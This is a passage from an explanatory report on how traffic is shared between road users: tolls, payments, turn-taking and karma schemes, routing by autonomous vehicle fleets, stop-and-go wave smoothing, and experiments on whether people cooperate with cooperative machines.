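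*Roots of Resistance*, which draws on five interviews with people involved in New York's debate, traces the opposition to concerns about fairness, doubts about whether the toll is necessary, and distrust. A driver who suspects the city will waste the revenue has a reasonable objection, because much of the toll's benefit depends on that money. New York's charge raised over $550 million after costs in its first year, and the money supports $15 billion of work on public transport, including new trains, signals and lifts. That work helps people who don't drive, but a driver without a good train connection gets little in return for the $9 toll.

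### Paying drivers instead

The city could also pay drivers who take the slower road. If a minute is worth 30 cents to everyone, a reward of $1.50 for using B produces the even split, just as a toll of $1.50 on A does. Each driver is then $1 better off than at the user equilibrium, but the rewards cost $450 a day, and 200 of the 300 people who collect them were already using B.

Charging drivers 75 cents on A and paying them 75 cents on B would avoid that cost. The difference is still $1.50, so drivers make the same choices, and the charges cover the rewards exactly. Everyone ends up with the equivalent of a 22.5-minute trip. This has the same effect as charging the toll and returning the revenue, but drivers can see where the money goes.

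Rewards alone can work on real commuters while they last. In 2006, a Dutch trial called Spitsmijden ("peak avoidance") offered regular rush-hour drivers between Zoetermeer and The Hague €3 to €7 for each morning they did not drive in the peak. They roughly halved their rush-hour car trips by leaving earlier or later, taking public transport or working from home. Most went back to their old habits when the payments stopped.

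The drivers had volunteered, so a whole city would probably respond less. The larger problem is that a permanent scheme would make driving cheaper overall. If a reward clears space at the peak, other people can fill it, and the city would have to pay them to stay away too. A toll doesn't have this problem, because newcomers also have to pay it. Rewards also require a record of when each person used to drive. Otherwise someone who never drove at rush hour could collect money for avoiding it.

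### Taking turns

Drivers can also take turns on the slow road without any payments. *Wardropian Cycles make traffic assignment both optimal and fair* (Hoffmann, Bujak and colleagues, 2025) proposes a timetable that keeps the best number of cars on each road every day but changes which drivers use it. A Wardropian cycle is complete when everyone making the same trip has had the same average travel time.

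On the two roads, a cycle takes two days. Half the drivers take A today and B tomorrow, and the other half do the reverse, so everyone gets the full 50-second saving on average.

To prove that such a cycle always exists, Hoffmann and colleagues put the drivers in a line and assign a road to each place in the line. Every day, all the drivers move up one place, and the one at the front goes to the back. Everyone has held every place once after as many days as there are drivers, so 600 drivers would take 600 days. They can move several places at a time if the number of places divides the number of drivers on every road exactly. With 300 drivers on each road, they can move 300 places a day, which gives the two-day cycle. If the best split were 301 and 299, no number above one would divide both, and the cycle would take 600 days.

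This makes the length of a cycle rather arbitrary. The researchers calculated cycles for 2,078 pairs of origins and destinations in a model of Barcelona. The median cycle was 11 days, but one pair in twenty needed more than 90 days and the longest cycle took 777 days. Few people would accept a slow road today if they had to wait two years for a fast one.

They therefore also propose a simpler rule. Each day, the system ranks drivers by how much time they have lost so far compared with the average for their trip, and gives the fastest routes to those who have lost most. Travel times may never become exactly equal, but in Barcelona the rule reduced the researchers' measure of inequality by 84% within five days and 93% within ten. It can also handle occasional drivers and traffic that changes from day to day, which a fixed timetable can't.

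Neither method helps people whose whole trip has become slower. The optimum reduces total travel time in the Barcelona model by 2 to 3%, but the average trip takes longer than at the user equilibrium for 17.5% of origin and destination pairs. Taking turns shares that loss among neighbours without removing it. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest ruling out any pattern that makes a pair worse off on average, but calculating a pattern that meets this condition is difficult, and they leave it to later work. They doubt that people who always lose would be happy with compensation.

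Taking turns also ignores how urgent a trip is. A driver with a plane to catch on a B day has to take B, while someone in no hurry may get A.

### Karma

Karma schemes are designed to give the fast road to whoever needs it most that day, without letting anyone buy it with money. *A self-contained karma economy for the dynamic allocation of common resources* (2022) describes the basic mechanism. Each person has a balance of points, which rises when they give way and falls when they take the shared resource. If the people with the most points always go first, people simply take turns. If people can choose how many points to bid, they can save points for days when they are in a hurry.

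The city could auction places on A each morning. The 300 highest bidders get A, and the system shares out the points they spend among everyone. Suppose each driver has an urgent trip one day in five, so that 120 of the 600 are in a hurry on any morning. If they all bid enough to win, the other 480 drivers compete for the remaining 180 places. Everyone still uses A half the time and averages 22.5 minutes, but urgent trips always take 20 minutes, whereas half of them would take 25 with a fixed timetable.

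A driver who pretended that every trip was urgent would soon run out of points. Money also discourages exaggeration, but some people have far more of it than others. *CARMA* (2022), which applies the idea to a road bottleneck, therefore doesn't allow people to buy or sell points. Tradable credits, an older alternative, let poorer drivers earn money by selling them, but also let richer drivers buy enough to use the fast road every day.

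However, people who get equal points still have different circumstances. A nurse who must clock in at seven every morning gets no more points than someone with flexible hours, and has no unimportant days on which to save them. *CARMA* also describes its bidding as hard to implement and less intuitive for commuters than other policies. An app could bid for commuters, but it would need information on how urgent each trip was. Hoffmann and colleagues add that a karma scheme reaches the system optimum only if its designers set the auction up correctly for the people who use it. In the example this is easy, because the city already knows that 300 drivers should win.

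### Catching people who cheat

Drivers who take turns can still save five minutes on every B day by taking A instead. Hoffmann and colleagues argue that drivers have no reason to leave the scheme, because they do better in it than at the user equilibrium. That would be true if the scheme collapsed as soon as one driver left, but everyone else keeps taking turns when a single driver cheats.

The scheme could survive a fair amount of cheating. If 100 of the 600 drivers always used A, the planner could keep the even split by sending each of the other 500 there on only two days in five. Those drivers would average 23 minutes, still slightly better than at the equilibrium. With 150 cheats, the honest drivers would gain nothing. Many would probably stop cooperating well before cheating reached that level, since they would see the same cars on A every morning.

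Hoffmann and colleagues mention expelling cheats as an optional punishment. This would not work on the two roads, because an expelled driver could use A every day. The city would have to fine people for using A on the wrong day or physically keep them off it. But the temptation to cheat is usually smaller in the Barcelona model, where the fastest and slowest routes differ by less than a minute for 80% of the pairs, which most drivers would put up with. Passengers in autonomous vehicles could not cheat if the operator chose the route.

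A toll is easier to enforce than a timetable or a karma auction, because nobody has to decide whether a driver was allowed on the road. In Stockholm, cameras photograph the number plates and the owner gets a monthly bill. The same cameras could enforce a timetable or an auction, but the system would have to check each car against a list of whose turn it was.

All of these schemes create records of where people drive. Hoffmann and colleagues say that theirs needs data only on which route a driver took, and that drivers could download their timetable once a month. Karma bids would reveal more, because a year of them would show which mornings mattered to a person, and perhaps when they had a job interview or a hospital appointment.

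## Routing by fleets of autonomous vehicles

An operator that routes a fleet of autonomous vehicles can send 300 cars down road B without having to persuade any drivers. Passengers can still choose to drive themselves or book a rival's car. The operator's own aims, such as profit or market share, may also differ from those of the city or even its passengers.

### How much of the traffic a planner must control

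Fleets will share the roads with human drivers, who react to what the fleets do. Researchers model this as Stackelberg routing, named after an economist who studied markets in which one firm moves first. *The Impact of Stackelberg Routing in General Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2007) defines it as routing in which a central authority directs a share of the traffic and the remaining drivers then choose their routes selfishly.

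On the two roads, route advice has no lasting effect until more than 200 drivers follow it. The same threshold applies to a public-spirited operator that sends its cars to B. Its first 200 cars, a third of the traffic, only displace human drivers from B to A. After that, no human drivers are left on B, so each extra controlled car there means one fewer car on A. The operator achieves the full gain with 300 cars, half of the traffic.

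Sharma and Williamson (2009), in *Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism*, prove a general rule for parallel roads whose delays rise linearly with traffic. Some roads carry less traffic at the user equilibrium than they should. The planner can reduce total travel time once it controls more cars than the least busy of these roads carries at equilibrium. Here the only such road is B, which carries 200 cars at equilibrium, so the planner must control more than 200.

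An operator that minimises only its own passengers' total travel time needs a much larger fleet before it does any good:

| Fleet cars out of 600 | Fleet serves everyone: share of possible saving | Average minutes, passengers / human drivers | Fleet serves its passengers: share of possible saving | Average minutes, passengers / human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0% | 23.3 / 23.3 | 0% | 23.3 / 23.3 |
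| 240 | 64% | 24.0 / 22.0 | 0% | 23.3 / 23.3 |
| 300 | 100% | 25.0 / 20.0 | 0% | 23.3 / 23.3 |
| 450 | 100% | 23.3 / 20.0 | 75% | 23.1 / 21.7 |
| 600 | 100% | 22.5 / none | 100% | 22.5 / none |

With 300 cars, the public-spirited operator achieves the whole saving, but its passengers take 25 minutes so that human drivers can take 20. Its passengers are better off on average than at the user equilibrium only when the fleet has more than 450 cars, three quarters of the traffic. The self-interested operator achieves no saving when its fleet is less than half of the traffic, because most of the benefit of moving a car off A goes to human drivers, whom it ignores.

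Real networks can need less control than this. Sharon, Albert and colleagues (2017), in *Traffic Optimization For a Mixture of Self-interested and Compliant Agents*, calculated the smallest controlled share that achieves the full system optimum on six standard road networks:

| Network | Time saved at the optimum | Share of traffic to control |
|---|---|---|
| Sioux Falls | 3.8% | 13% |
| Eastern Massachusetts | 3.0% | 20% |
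| Anaheim | 1.8% | 20% |
| Chicago, simplified | 2.3% | 27% |
| Philadelphia | 3.4% | 50% |
| Chicago region | 5.1% | 53% |

The planner can leave human drivers alone on any route that, at the optimum, is the fastest for their trip and has the lowest marginal social cost. Road A meets both conditions, but road B isn't the fastest, so only the 300 drivers on A can be human. Many trips in a real city have just one sensible route, and the planner doesn't need to control those. Larger networks need more control because their optimum uses more routes, and a smaller proportion of those routes are the fastest for their trips.

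These shares are minimums, and they assume the planner controls exactly the right cars. A fleet's customers might mostly make trips whose routes can't be improved. Sharon and colleagues' method can check whether a given set of cars is enough. If they aren't, finding the best way to use them is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient method that works for every large network.

Thresholds also appear on a much smaller scale. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) models how cars choose lanes where traffic joins and leaves a highway, and finds that the benefit of autonomous vehicles increases in distinct stages as their share grows. A small pilot could therefore lead a city to conclude wrongly that such a scheme doesn't work.

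### When considerate cars make traffic worse

On the two roads, too few controlled cars do no harm, but Yi and Wei (2026) show in *Routing Equilibrium in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks with Altruistic Autonomous Agents* that they can increase total travel time on some other networks. In their model, human drivers take the fastest route, while each autonomous car takes the one with the lowest marginal social cost. Introducing these cars never increases total travel time on parallel roads, or on several sets of parallel roads in a row. It makes no difference on any network where all routes take equally long when empty, since both kinds of car then rank the routes in the same order.

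Their example is a version of Braess's network with an additional direct road from start to finish. Human drivers need about 13.9 units of time and avoid the direct road, which takes 18.3. The marginal social cost of every other route is at least 18.8, so an altruistic car takes the direct road, which would reduce the total travel time if the human drivers kept to their routes. They change routes in response, however, and their total saving is 4.38 units, slightly less than the 4.41 that the altruistic car loses.

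Total travel time rises until about 5% of cars are altruistic, then begins to fall. The increase is at most about 0.1%, and Yi and Wei had to choose the direct road's travel time carefully to produce it. It also depends on the altruistic cars not anticipating how selfish drivers will respond. A Stackelberg leader could always do at least as well as the user equilibrium by sending its cars where selfish drivers would have gone.

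Yi and Wei also prove that, with ordinary delay curves, it makes no difference whether one operator routes all the altruistic cars or each car decides for itself, so long as neither anticipates how human drivers will respond. A city could therefore get the same result from privately owned cars with the right software, if their owners agreed to use it.

### Before other drivers adapt

The threshold of one third applies only if human drivers have had time to find the fastest road. Suppose a fleet replaces 120 of the 600 drivers, with 80 of its cars on A and 40 on B, and the operator moves the 80 cars from A to B. Until the human drivers react, there are 320 cars on A and 280 on B. Trips take 20.7 minutes on A and 24.7 minutes on B, and the fleet has achieved 96% of the possible saving with a fifth of the traffic.

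The 160 human drivers on B could now save four minutes by taking A. The saving disappears once half of them have switched. The switch could take months if most people drive from habit, or days if they all check a navigation app. After an accident or a sudden road closure, few drivers have time to work out the new pattern, so even a small fleet could be useful.

Slow adaptation can hurt human drivers too. If a fleet uses the same routing every day on the two roads, at least one road is no busier than at the user equilibrium, so drivers who have fully adapted never need more than 23.3 minutes. Drivers who keep to their old routes may need longer.

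Psarou, Rams and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Autonomous Vehicle Routing Needs Social Awareness for Coexistence with Human Drivers*, simulated routing by autonomous cars in Ingolstadt, Germany, and Provins, France. In the Ingolstadt model, 1,035 human drivers spent 300 days settling into their routes. Autonomous cars then replaced 40% of them and learned by trial and error over 10,000 simulated days, while the remaining drivers kept their habits. When each autonomous car minimised its own travel time, the autonomous cars' travel times fell by 3.7% and the human drivers' rose by 1.7%.

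Psarou and colleagues then made each autonomous car count a tenth of the delay it caused others, which they measured by simulating the same day again without that car. Human drivers' loss fell to 1.1%, and the saving for all traffic rose from 0.5% to 0.9%. The researchers report that the autonomous cars also gained, but only by 0.05 percentage points, while results varied by about 0.7 points between runs. It is safer to conclude that the change left the autonomous cars no worse off on average.

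When the autonomous cars increased their weighting to count a fifth of the delay they caused others, human drivers gained another 0.1 points, but the autonomous cars lost 1.3 and traffic as a whole lost 0.5. In theory, total travel time should be lowest when cars count the full delay, so the losses probably come from how the cars learn. Hundreds of them are changing routes at once, and each has to work out its effect on a thousand others.

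Averages also hide which passengers have longer trips. In another test, only the most influential tenth of the autonomous cars were routed to account for the delay they caused. Their trips became 0.2% longer than before the fleet arrived, while the other autonomous cars' trips became 4.2% shorter. An operator would have to rotate the longer trips among passengers or compensate those who always got them.

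The human drivers in this simulation never react, so it describes at most the first months after a fleet arrives. In *Social implications of coexistence of CAVs and human drivers* (Jamróz, Akman and colleagues, 2025), human drivers learn from experience, while a fleet with, for example, 10% of the cars coordinates its routes each day. Whether human drivers gain or lose then depends on the fleet's aim. An altruistic fleet could help them a great deal, but according to the preprint, *Social impact of CAVs* (2024), even a modest fleet that only minimises its own total travel time can leave them worse off as a side effect.

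### A fleet that wants every customer

A commercial operator may care more about the number of its customers than about their travel time. Jamróz and colleagues, whose paper supplied the two-road example, consider a future in which every car can drive itself and joining the fleet means flicking a switch. Anyone can leave on any morning. A person stays if

γ × (average time in the fleet) ≤ time on the fastest road

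where γ is the personal factor that compares a minute in a fleet car with a minute of driving.

Suppose all 600 people are in the fleet, which maintains the system optimum and gives everyone equal turns on each road. Their trips average 22.5 minutes, but someone who leaves the fleet can take A every day and arrive in 20. The operator can keep everyone only if each person's factor is at most 20/22.5, or 8/9, which means a minute in the fleet car must feel at least 11% less burdensome than a minute of driving. Jamróz and colleagues call this restrictive, since some people will dislike automated cars or not care who is driving.

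The operator can do better by treating customers differently. If half of its customers have a factor of 1 and the other half 0.8 or less, it can always send the first group down A and the second down B. The second group find 25 minutes on B no worse than driving on A, so nobody has a reason to leave and traffic stays at the optimum. But the operator has to estimate each customer's factor, presumably from their behaviour, and customers who realised this would have a reason to complain about B even if they didn't mind it.

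If everyone's factor is exactly 1, the user equilibrium is the only fixed routing that keeps everyone. A company that controlled every car in the city would then save nobody any time compared with drivers choosing their own routes.

No fixed routing can keep a person whose factor is above 1, because they can always drive the fastest road themselves. Jamróz and colleagues found that an operator can keep some of these people by making it impossible to know which road is fastest. Their example has two identical roads that each take 10 minutes when empty and 20 minutes if all 600 cars use the same one. Of the 600 people, 540 like automated cars and have a factor of 0.7, and the other 60 dislike them and have a factor of 1.3.

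The sensible routing puts 300 cars on each road, and every trip takes 15 minutes. The 60 drive themselves, because 15 minutes in the fleet would feel like 19.5. To win them over, the operator tosses a coin every morning, sends the 540 down one road, and promises the 60 the other, empty one:

| | The 540 | The 60 | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even split; the 60 drive themselves | 15 minutes, feels like 10.5 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
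| Random jam; everyone is in the fleet | 19 minutes, feels like 13.3 | 11 minutes, feels like 14.3 | 18.2 minutes |
| What a person who left the fleet would expect under the random jam | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | |

Nobody leaves the fleet, although the average trip is now 21% longer. Anyone who drives alone has an even chance of hitting the jam, and their trip takes 15 minutes on average. If being late is twice as bad for them as being early, their best plan is to allow 19 minutes every day and arrive eight minutes early half the time. Driving alone then feels as bad as a trip that always takes 19 minutes, which makes staying in the fleet even more attractive.

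The paper also describes how an operator could reach this outcome. The operator first copies the routes people would have chosen for themselves, and the 540 join because they like being driven. It then sends all of them down one road at random, which they still prefer to driving. Finally, it offers the 60 a guaranteed trip on the clear road.

Like private advice to drivers, the scheme would fail if people could check a live traffic map. The operator would also have to keep its cars on the road for longer to carry the same number of people, which is expensive. And the model has only one fleet, so the 540 can't move to a rival that avoids the jam. The example is therefore better evidence that operators have a bad incentive than that they will act on it.

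A regulator could watch for travel times that swing between two values for no obvious reason. This pattern is distinctive and would justify an investigation whatever the operator's motive. *Detection of coordinated fleet vehicles in route choice urban games* (2025) shows that an operator who aimed only to lengthen human drivers' trips would also send the whole fleet down one of two identical roads, chosen at random.

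### What passengers might put up with

All of this depends on how real passengers feel about time in an automated car, and on whether they would accept a slower route chosen to benefit other traffic. There seems to be no direct evidence on the second question. *From Trial to Deployment* (2025) reports a survey conducted mainly in Wuhan, China, where driverless taxis operate commercially. It found considerable trust and acceptance, perhaps because people had seen the service working, but people who are happy to ride in a robotaxi could still object to a slower route.

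Shared rides offer a closer comparison. *Joint pricing and matching for dynamic high-capacity ride-sharing considering passengers' choice uncertainty* (2026) includes a survey on how large a discount passengers would want for sharing a ride that involved a detour. When the detour added 40% to the travel time, more people accepted as the discount grew, but each further increase added fewer people than the last. Road B adds only 25% to the trip on A, and its passengers would not have to share the car, so they might accept a smaller discount. However, passengers in a shared car can see why they are making a detour, while those on road B would have to trust the operator that theirs helped anyone.

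Passengers may also be less forgiving of a detour than drivers who volunteer for one, because passengers are paying. Taxi customers tend to suspect overcharging when they notice a longer route, and a phone that shows a faster one makes it easy to notice. A passenger who is reading or asleep may not mind an extra five minutes, but a car that spends five more minutes on each trip serves fewer customers. Even an operator with very patient passengers would therefore need a payment or a legal obligation to use road B for the public good.

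### Cooperation with road authorities

Navigation companies usually recommend the fastest route for each user, while road authorities try to reduce congestion for everyone. SOCRATES 2.0, a European project, brought both groups together with car manufacturers and tested joint route advice on real roads, but the results were inconclusive. *Impact of stakeholder cooperation for centralized route guidance* (Calvert, van den Burg and Taale, 2025) therefore simulates what such cooperation could achieve, using a model of Milan's ring roads with 641 km of road and about 112,000 trips in a long morning peak.

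In the model, an intermediary collects everyone's data and recommends routes that avoid congestion. It treats a road above 95% of its capacity as 10 to 25% slower than it really is, depending on the scenario, which diverts traffic without sending anyone on a very long detour. Without autonomous vehicles, 70% of drivers ignore all advice and 20% can be influenced by navigation companies. Autonomous vehicles always follow their company's route. Compared with no cooperation, total delay falls by these amounts:

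| Arrangement | No autonomous vehicles | Only autonomous vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Companies share data but still give selfish advice | 0.4% | 1.4% |
| Some companies also recommend the intermediary's routes | 1.0% | 4.1% |
| All companies must recommend them, but users may refuse | 2.1% | 7.3% |
| All companies must recommend them and users must obey | 4.2% | 12.5% |

Autonomous vehicles that follow their assigned routes reduce delay only slightly if the companies routing them don't cooperate. When every vehicle on the road is autonomous and the companies only share data, delay falls by 1.4%. Compulsory cooperation between companies reduces delay by more than that, even with no autonomous vehicles. Delay falls most when vehicles follow their assigned routes and the companies share a common aim.

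The 12.5% reduction in delay cuts total travel time by only 1.1%, or about 11 seconds on an average trip of 17 minutes, because delay is only about a tenth of total travel time in this model. That is much less than the 5 to 8% that Çolak and colleagues found for perfect coordination in five cities, partly because the Milan model is less congested to begin with, and partly because its routing method avoids jams by a simple rule instead of calculating the system optimum.

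The exact percentages deserve little weight because Calvert and colleagues set the level of congestion by expert judgement, without checking it against traffic counts, and tested only one network. Their model also leaves out the loss of capacity once a jam has formed, so it may understate the value of preventing jams. Cooperation could matter more during disruptions. Calvert and colleagues cite an earlier simulation of a tunnel closure in Stockholm, in which coordinated advice reduced delay by 17%.

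Compulsory cooperation would also stop passengers from leaving one fleet for another with faster routes, since every company would have to use the same routes. But it would have to cover people who drive themselves too, because they could otherwise take the roads that the fleets had left clear. Calvert and colleagues also warn that companies have less reason to invest in better routing if they can't compete on speed.

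## Cooperative machines and the people who exploit them

Once a car is on road A or road B, its software still has to decide every few seconds how much room to leave, how hard to brake and whether to let another driver in. These choices delay passengers by seconds instead of minutes. But other drivers can see them, and can take advantage of a car that leaves extra room by pushing into the gap.

### How one steady car smooths the traffic behind it

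A slight tap on the brakes can ripple through a line of cars and cause a jam for no apparent reason, as INFORMS's *Massive CAV Experiment in Nashville Pits Machine Learning against Traffic Jams* (2023) explains. Each driver reacts a little late to the car in front and has to brake a little harder than that car did, until eventually someone stops. This stop-and-go wave then travels backwards along the road as cars drive through it.

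*Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes an experiment with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre circular track. According to *Control of multi-agent systems* (2023), ordinary driving produced a stable wave after about 90 seconds. One car then switched to controlled, steady driving, which damped the wave, but it came back when that car returned to normal driving. Temple University (2023) reports that a single controlled car smoothed the driving of 20 others and cut fuel consumption by 40%. In some runs a trained human driver did the same job, so automation wasn't essential.

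The steady car works as a buffer. Suppose the car in front alternates between ten seconds at 5 metres per second and ten seconds at 15. A car following at a steady 10 metres per second catches up by 50 metres during each slow spell and falls back by 50 metres during each fast one. With 50 metres of spare room, it never has to brake, and the wave never reaches the drivers behind it. Its passengers travel at the same average speed as everyone else and arrive at most five seconds later, the time it takes to cover the extra gap.

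This is a much smaller sacrifice than the five minutes on road B, and the passengers get a smoother ride in return. Most of the benefit still goes to other people, because one car makes the sacrifice by leaving the gap and everyone behind it saves fuel.

### The Nashville test

In November 2022, the CIRCLES research consortium tried this on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. For five days, it put 100 specially equipped cars into the morning rush hour while cameras tracked every vehicle along a four-mile stretch.

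*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two layers. A central planner combined commercial traffic data, about three minutes old, with the speeds that the 100 cars reported every second, and sent each car a target speed. On 97 of the cars, the onboard software could only adjust the ordinary adaptive cruise control, by electronically pressing the steering wheel buttons that set the maximum speed and the following gap (roughly 1.2, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds).

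The researchers trained this software in simulation with reinforcement learning. At each moment, its score was

1 − c₁·a² − c₂·(v − v*)² − c₃·(average fuel use) − c₄·(1 if the gap is too small or too large)

where a is the car's acceleration, v is its speed, v* is the planner's target and the c's are weights. The fuel term is an average over a group of simulated vehicles, so the software had a reason to save fuel for other drivers as well. The last term stopped the car from dropping too far back. The team also prevented the software from setting a speed more than 15 miles per hour below the car's recent average, partly to make its driving socially acceptable.

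Before the results were in, Alexandre Bayen, who led the effort and later worked on Google's rerouting experiment, told Fortune (2022) that he expected controlling less than 5% of traffic to cut energy use by 10% without changing average speeds. Benjamin Seibold, a mathematician on the project, said that such cars would not eliminate congestion, according to Temple University's *Experiment on smart interstate may pave the way to better fuel efficiency* (2022).

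Later results are encouraging but partial. *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports that a single car driving differently in one of the four lanes reduced swings in speed and differences in speed between vehicles. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a summary of the Berkeley team's account, reports energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. Those savings are for nearby traffic, so they don't confirm Bayen's 10% for the whole road.

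Smoother driving doesn't always save much fuel. In simulations of ten-car platoons, *Traffic smoothing through automated vehicle control with optimal parameter selection* (2025) found that a different controller reduced oscillations by up to 47% but fuel consumption by less than 3%. The 40% saving on the circular track is probably close to the best case, because nobody could change lanes and every car kept driving back into the same wave.

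### Drivers who take the gap

On a busy highway, drivers tend to cut in when a car leaves 50 metres of empty road ahead of it. The CIRCLES researchers expected this, and *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes simulations in which the probability of a cut-in, fitted to data from I-24, depends on the size of the gap and the speed of the car ahead. For some of the cars, Lee and colleagues also wrote software that recognises a harmless cut-in and slows the car gently. In one recorded case, a driver moved in 65 metres ahead. The main controller would have braked sharply, but the extra software smoothed its response over 2.9 seconds.

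The passengers lose less time to cut-ins than they might think. Each car that moves in and stays delays the car behind by about two seconds, the time it takes to cover the extra room. If somebody cut in every minute of a 25-minute trip on road B, the passengers would arrive 50 seconds late. But a cut-in also uses up the buffer, and a car that has to brake to restore the buffer can start the kind of wave it was meant to absorb.

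*The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (Song, 2026) models what happens if drivers learn that automated cars always give way. A driver who wants to change lanes weighs the gain in speed against the risk of a conflict over the next ten seconds. An automated car brakes at once, so the conflict is over in a second or two, and the driver accepts a gap as small as 12 metres. A human driver is assumed to hold their speed, so the driver changing lanes waits for a gap of about 23 metres.

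Song then estimates the effect on a stretch of road where many vehicles change lanes. When half of the cars are automated, the road's capacity falls by about 7%, from 1,400 vehicles an hour to 1,300. The loss is greatest when about 45% of cars are automated, because the road then has many automated cars and many human drivers who exploit them. Capacity exceeds that of all-human traffic only when more than 85% of cars are automated.

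The 7% figure depends heavily on assumptions. For the road as a whole, Song uses gaps of 10 and 30 metres, which are further apart than the 12 and 23 metres that the model of individual drivers produced. He also assumes that each aggressive cut-in disturbs traffic for 20 seconds. With five seconds, the loss is about 1%. Human drivers also sometimes give way, and an automated car doesn't have to do so every time. The model is therefore a warning about one way of programming cars and contains no observations of drivers behaving like this.

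### When courtesy pays

Highways would work badly if drivers never let each other in. *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles* (Jiang, Xie and Evans, 2023) compares five rules for deciding when a car should let another in. The simulated highway has roadworks and three sections where traffic joins and leaves. All the cars are automated, and a car that needs to change lanes sends a request to the car it would move in front of.

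The table applies the rules to two merges. In the first, the merging car speeds up from 1 to 9 metres per second and the car behind slows from 15 to 9. In the second, the merging car speeds up from 3 to 8 and the car behind slows from 15 to 7. The first two rules need a threshold, here 7 metres per second, and the last needs an average speed for all traffic, here 15.

| Rule | The car behind gives way if | First merge | Second merge |
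|---|---|---|---|
| Egoism | its own loss of speed is within the threshold | yes | no |
| Altruism | the merging car's gain is within the threshold | no | yes |
| Local utilitarianism | the gain is at least as large as the loss | yes | no |
| Local maximin | the lower of the two speeds rises | yes | yes |
| Egalitarianism | the two speeds end up closer to the average | yes | yes |

The altruism rule is oddly named, since under it a car does not give way to the merging cars that would gain the most speed. The egoism rule led to higher average speeds than the altruism rule in moderate and heavy traffic, but this is not evidence that selfishness improves traffic. The car behind usually loses less speed than the merging car gains, so at the same threshold it gives way more often under the egoism rule.

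Local utilitarianism did best on speed, safety and fairness. It considers only two cars, so it is far simpler than calculating an optimum for the whole road. In heavy traffic, egalitarianism failed even to produce equal speeds. Once the average speed had fallen, letting a slow car speed up could take both cars further from the average, so cars stopped giving way and the average fell again.

In light traffic, courtesy is a sacrifice: the higher Jiang and colleagues set the courtesy level, the slower the cars that gave way. In heavy traffic the pattern reversed, and those cars became faster. At the roadworks in heavy traffic, courtesy helped every lane:

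| Average speed at the roadworks | Nobody gives way | Medium courtesy (egoism rule) |
|---|---|---|
| Closed lane | 19 km/h | 98 km/h |
| Middle lane | 96 km/h | 104 km/h |
| Left lane | 96 km/h | 117 km/h |

The open lanes probably speed up because a car that merges at close to full speed disturbs them less than one that merges from a crawl. But a driver in the middle lane benefits mainly from other drivers letting cars in. A single car that never let anyone in would keep nearly all of that benefit and avoid the delay of giving way, so this is still a social dilemma.

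A few discourteous cars can also badly disrupt merging traffic. Jiang and colleagues gave cars different courtesy levels, taken from a survey of 182 people about crash choices. The average level was fairly high, yet in one or two runs out of ten, merging traffic slowed to below 18 km/h and no cars gave way at all. The researchers think the least courteous cars let a queue build up, and by then merging cars were so slow that letting them in would have put even courteous cars at too great a disadvantage.

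Designers can also make a car's courtesy adjustable. *Vehicle path and traffic flow optimization via lane changing* (2023) describes a lane-changing rule with a setting that runs from purely egoistic to more altruistic, much like the weight on the social good in routing. At one value, a car changes lanes only if this increases the combined acceleration of all affected cars. Jiang and colleagues suggest that cars could earn credits for giving way and spend them later, as in a karma scheme. They also note that someone could abuse this by slowing down on purpose to open an attractive gap and sell it.

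### Whether people repay cooperation

All the cars in that simulation follow their rules, but a human driver who meets a cooperative machine can choose whether to cooperate in return.

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) describe two cars approaching from opposite directions on a road narrowed by a broken-down truck. If both slow down, they can pass each other safely. A driver who expects the other to slow down can push through and force the other to brake. If both push, both have to stop and lose time. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, a social dilemma with two players.

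The researchers tested this kind of choice with two games played for money. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second player. The second player can then give both of them 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. The second player already knows that the first has cooperated, so taking the 100 points can't be a defence against being cheated.

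Each participant played one game once, with a partner they knew to be either a human or an AI. The 604 participants in the United States came from a 2021 study by some of the same researchers, and the 600 in Japan were new. The AI's choices were random draws that matched how often people had cooperated in the same role. These are the shares who cooperated:

| | US, with a human | US, with an AI | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI |
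|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% | 68% | 79% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% | 41% | 42% |

Americans trusted the AI as readily as they trusted people, so they evidently expected it to cooperate. But when the AI did cooperate, two thirds of American second players took the money instead of cooperating in return. Their odds of cooperating with an AI were about a sixth of their odds with a human (odds ratio 0.17, 95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.34). The difference in the Prisoner's Dilemma was smaller and only just statistically significant.

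Karpus and colleagues conclude that this exploitation is absent in Japan, but their data don't support so strong a claim. Japanese second players also cooperated less with the AI than with humans, by 10 percentage points, and the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a difference that size. The evidence for a difference between countries is stronger in the Trust game, where the gap between human and AI partners was clearly smaller in Japan. The Prisoner's Dilemma showed no clear difference between the countries.

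Guilt may be one reason for this. On a scale from 0 to 6, Americans rated their guilt afterwards at an average of 1.5 if they had exploited a human and 0.7 if they had exploited an AI. Japanese participants who had exploited an AI averaged 2.5. This is only a correlation, and the researchers don't know why the countries differ. People in Japan may be more willing to believe that machines have feelings, or more likely to think of a person who could lose out.

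Machines that always cooperate may also lead people to do less. *The art of compensation* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2024) models groups that lose their savings, with some probability, unless enough members contribute to a common goal. When that risk is high and the machines contribute reliably, the simulated people learn to leave the contributions to them, but they contribute more when the machines contribute too little. In an experiment the paper cites, AI agents replaced three of six group members. These groups were no more successful than all-human ones, but their human members kept more of their money.

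### Fair agents do better than generous ones

A machine can be designed to act somewhere between always cooperating and being selfish. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave the language model GPT-4 one of three personas. The "cooperative" agent tried to maximise the joint result, the "selfish" agent tried to maximise only its own points, and the "fair" agent balanced the two while slightly favouring itself.

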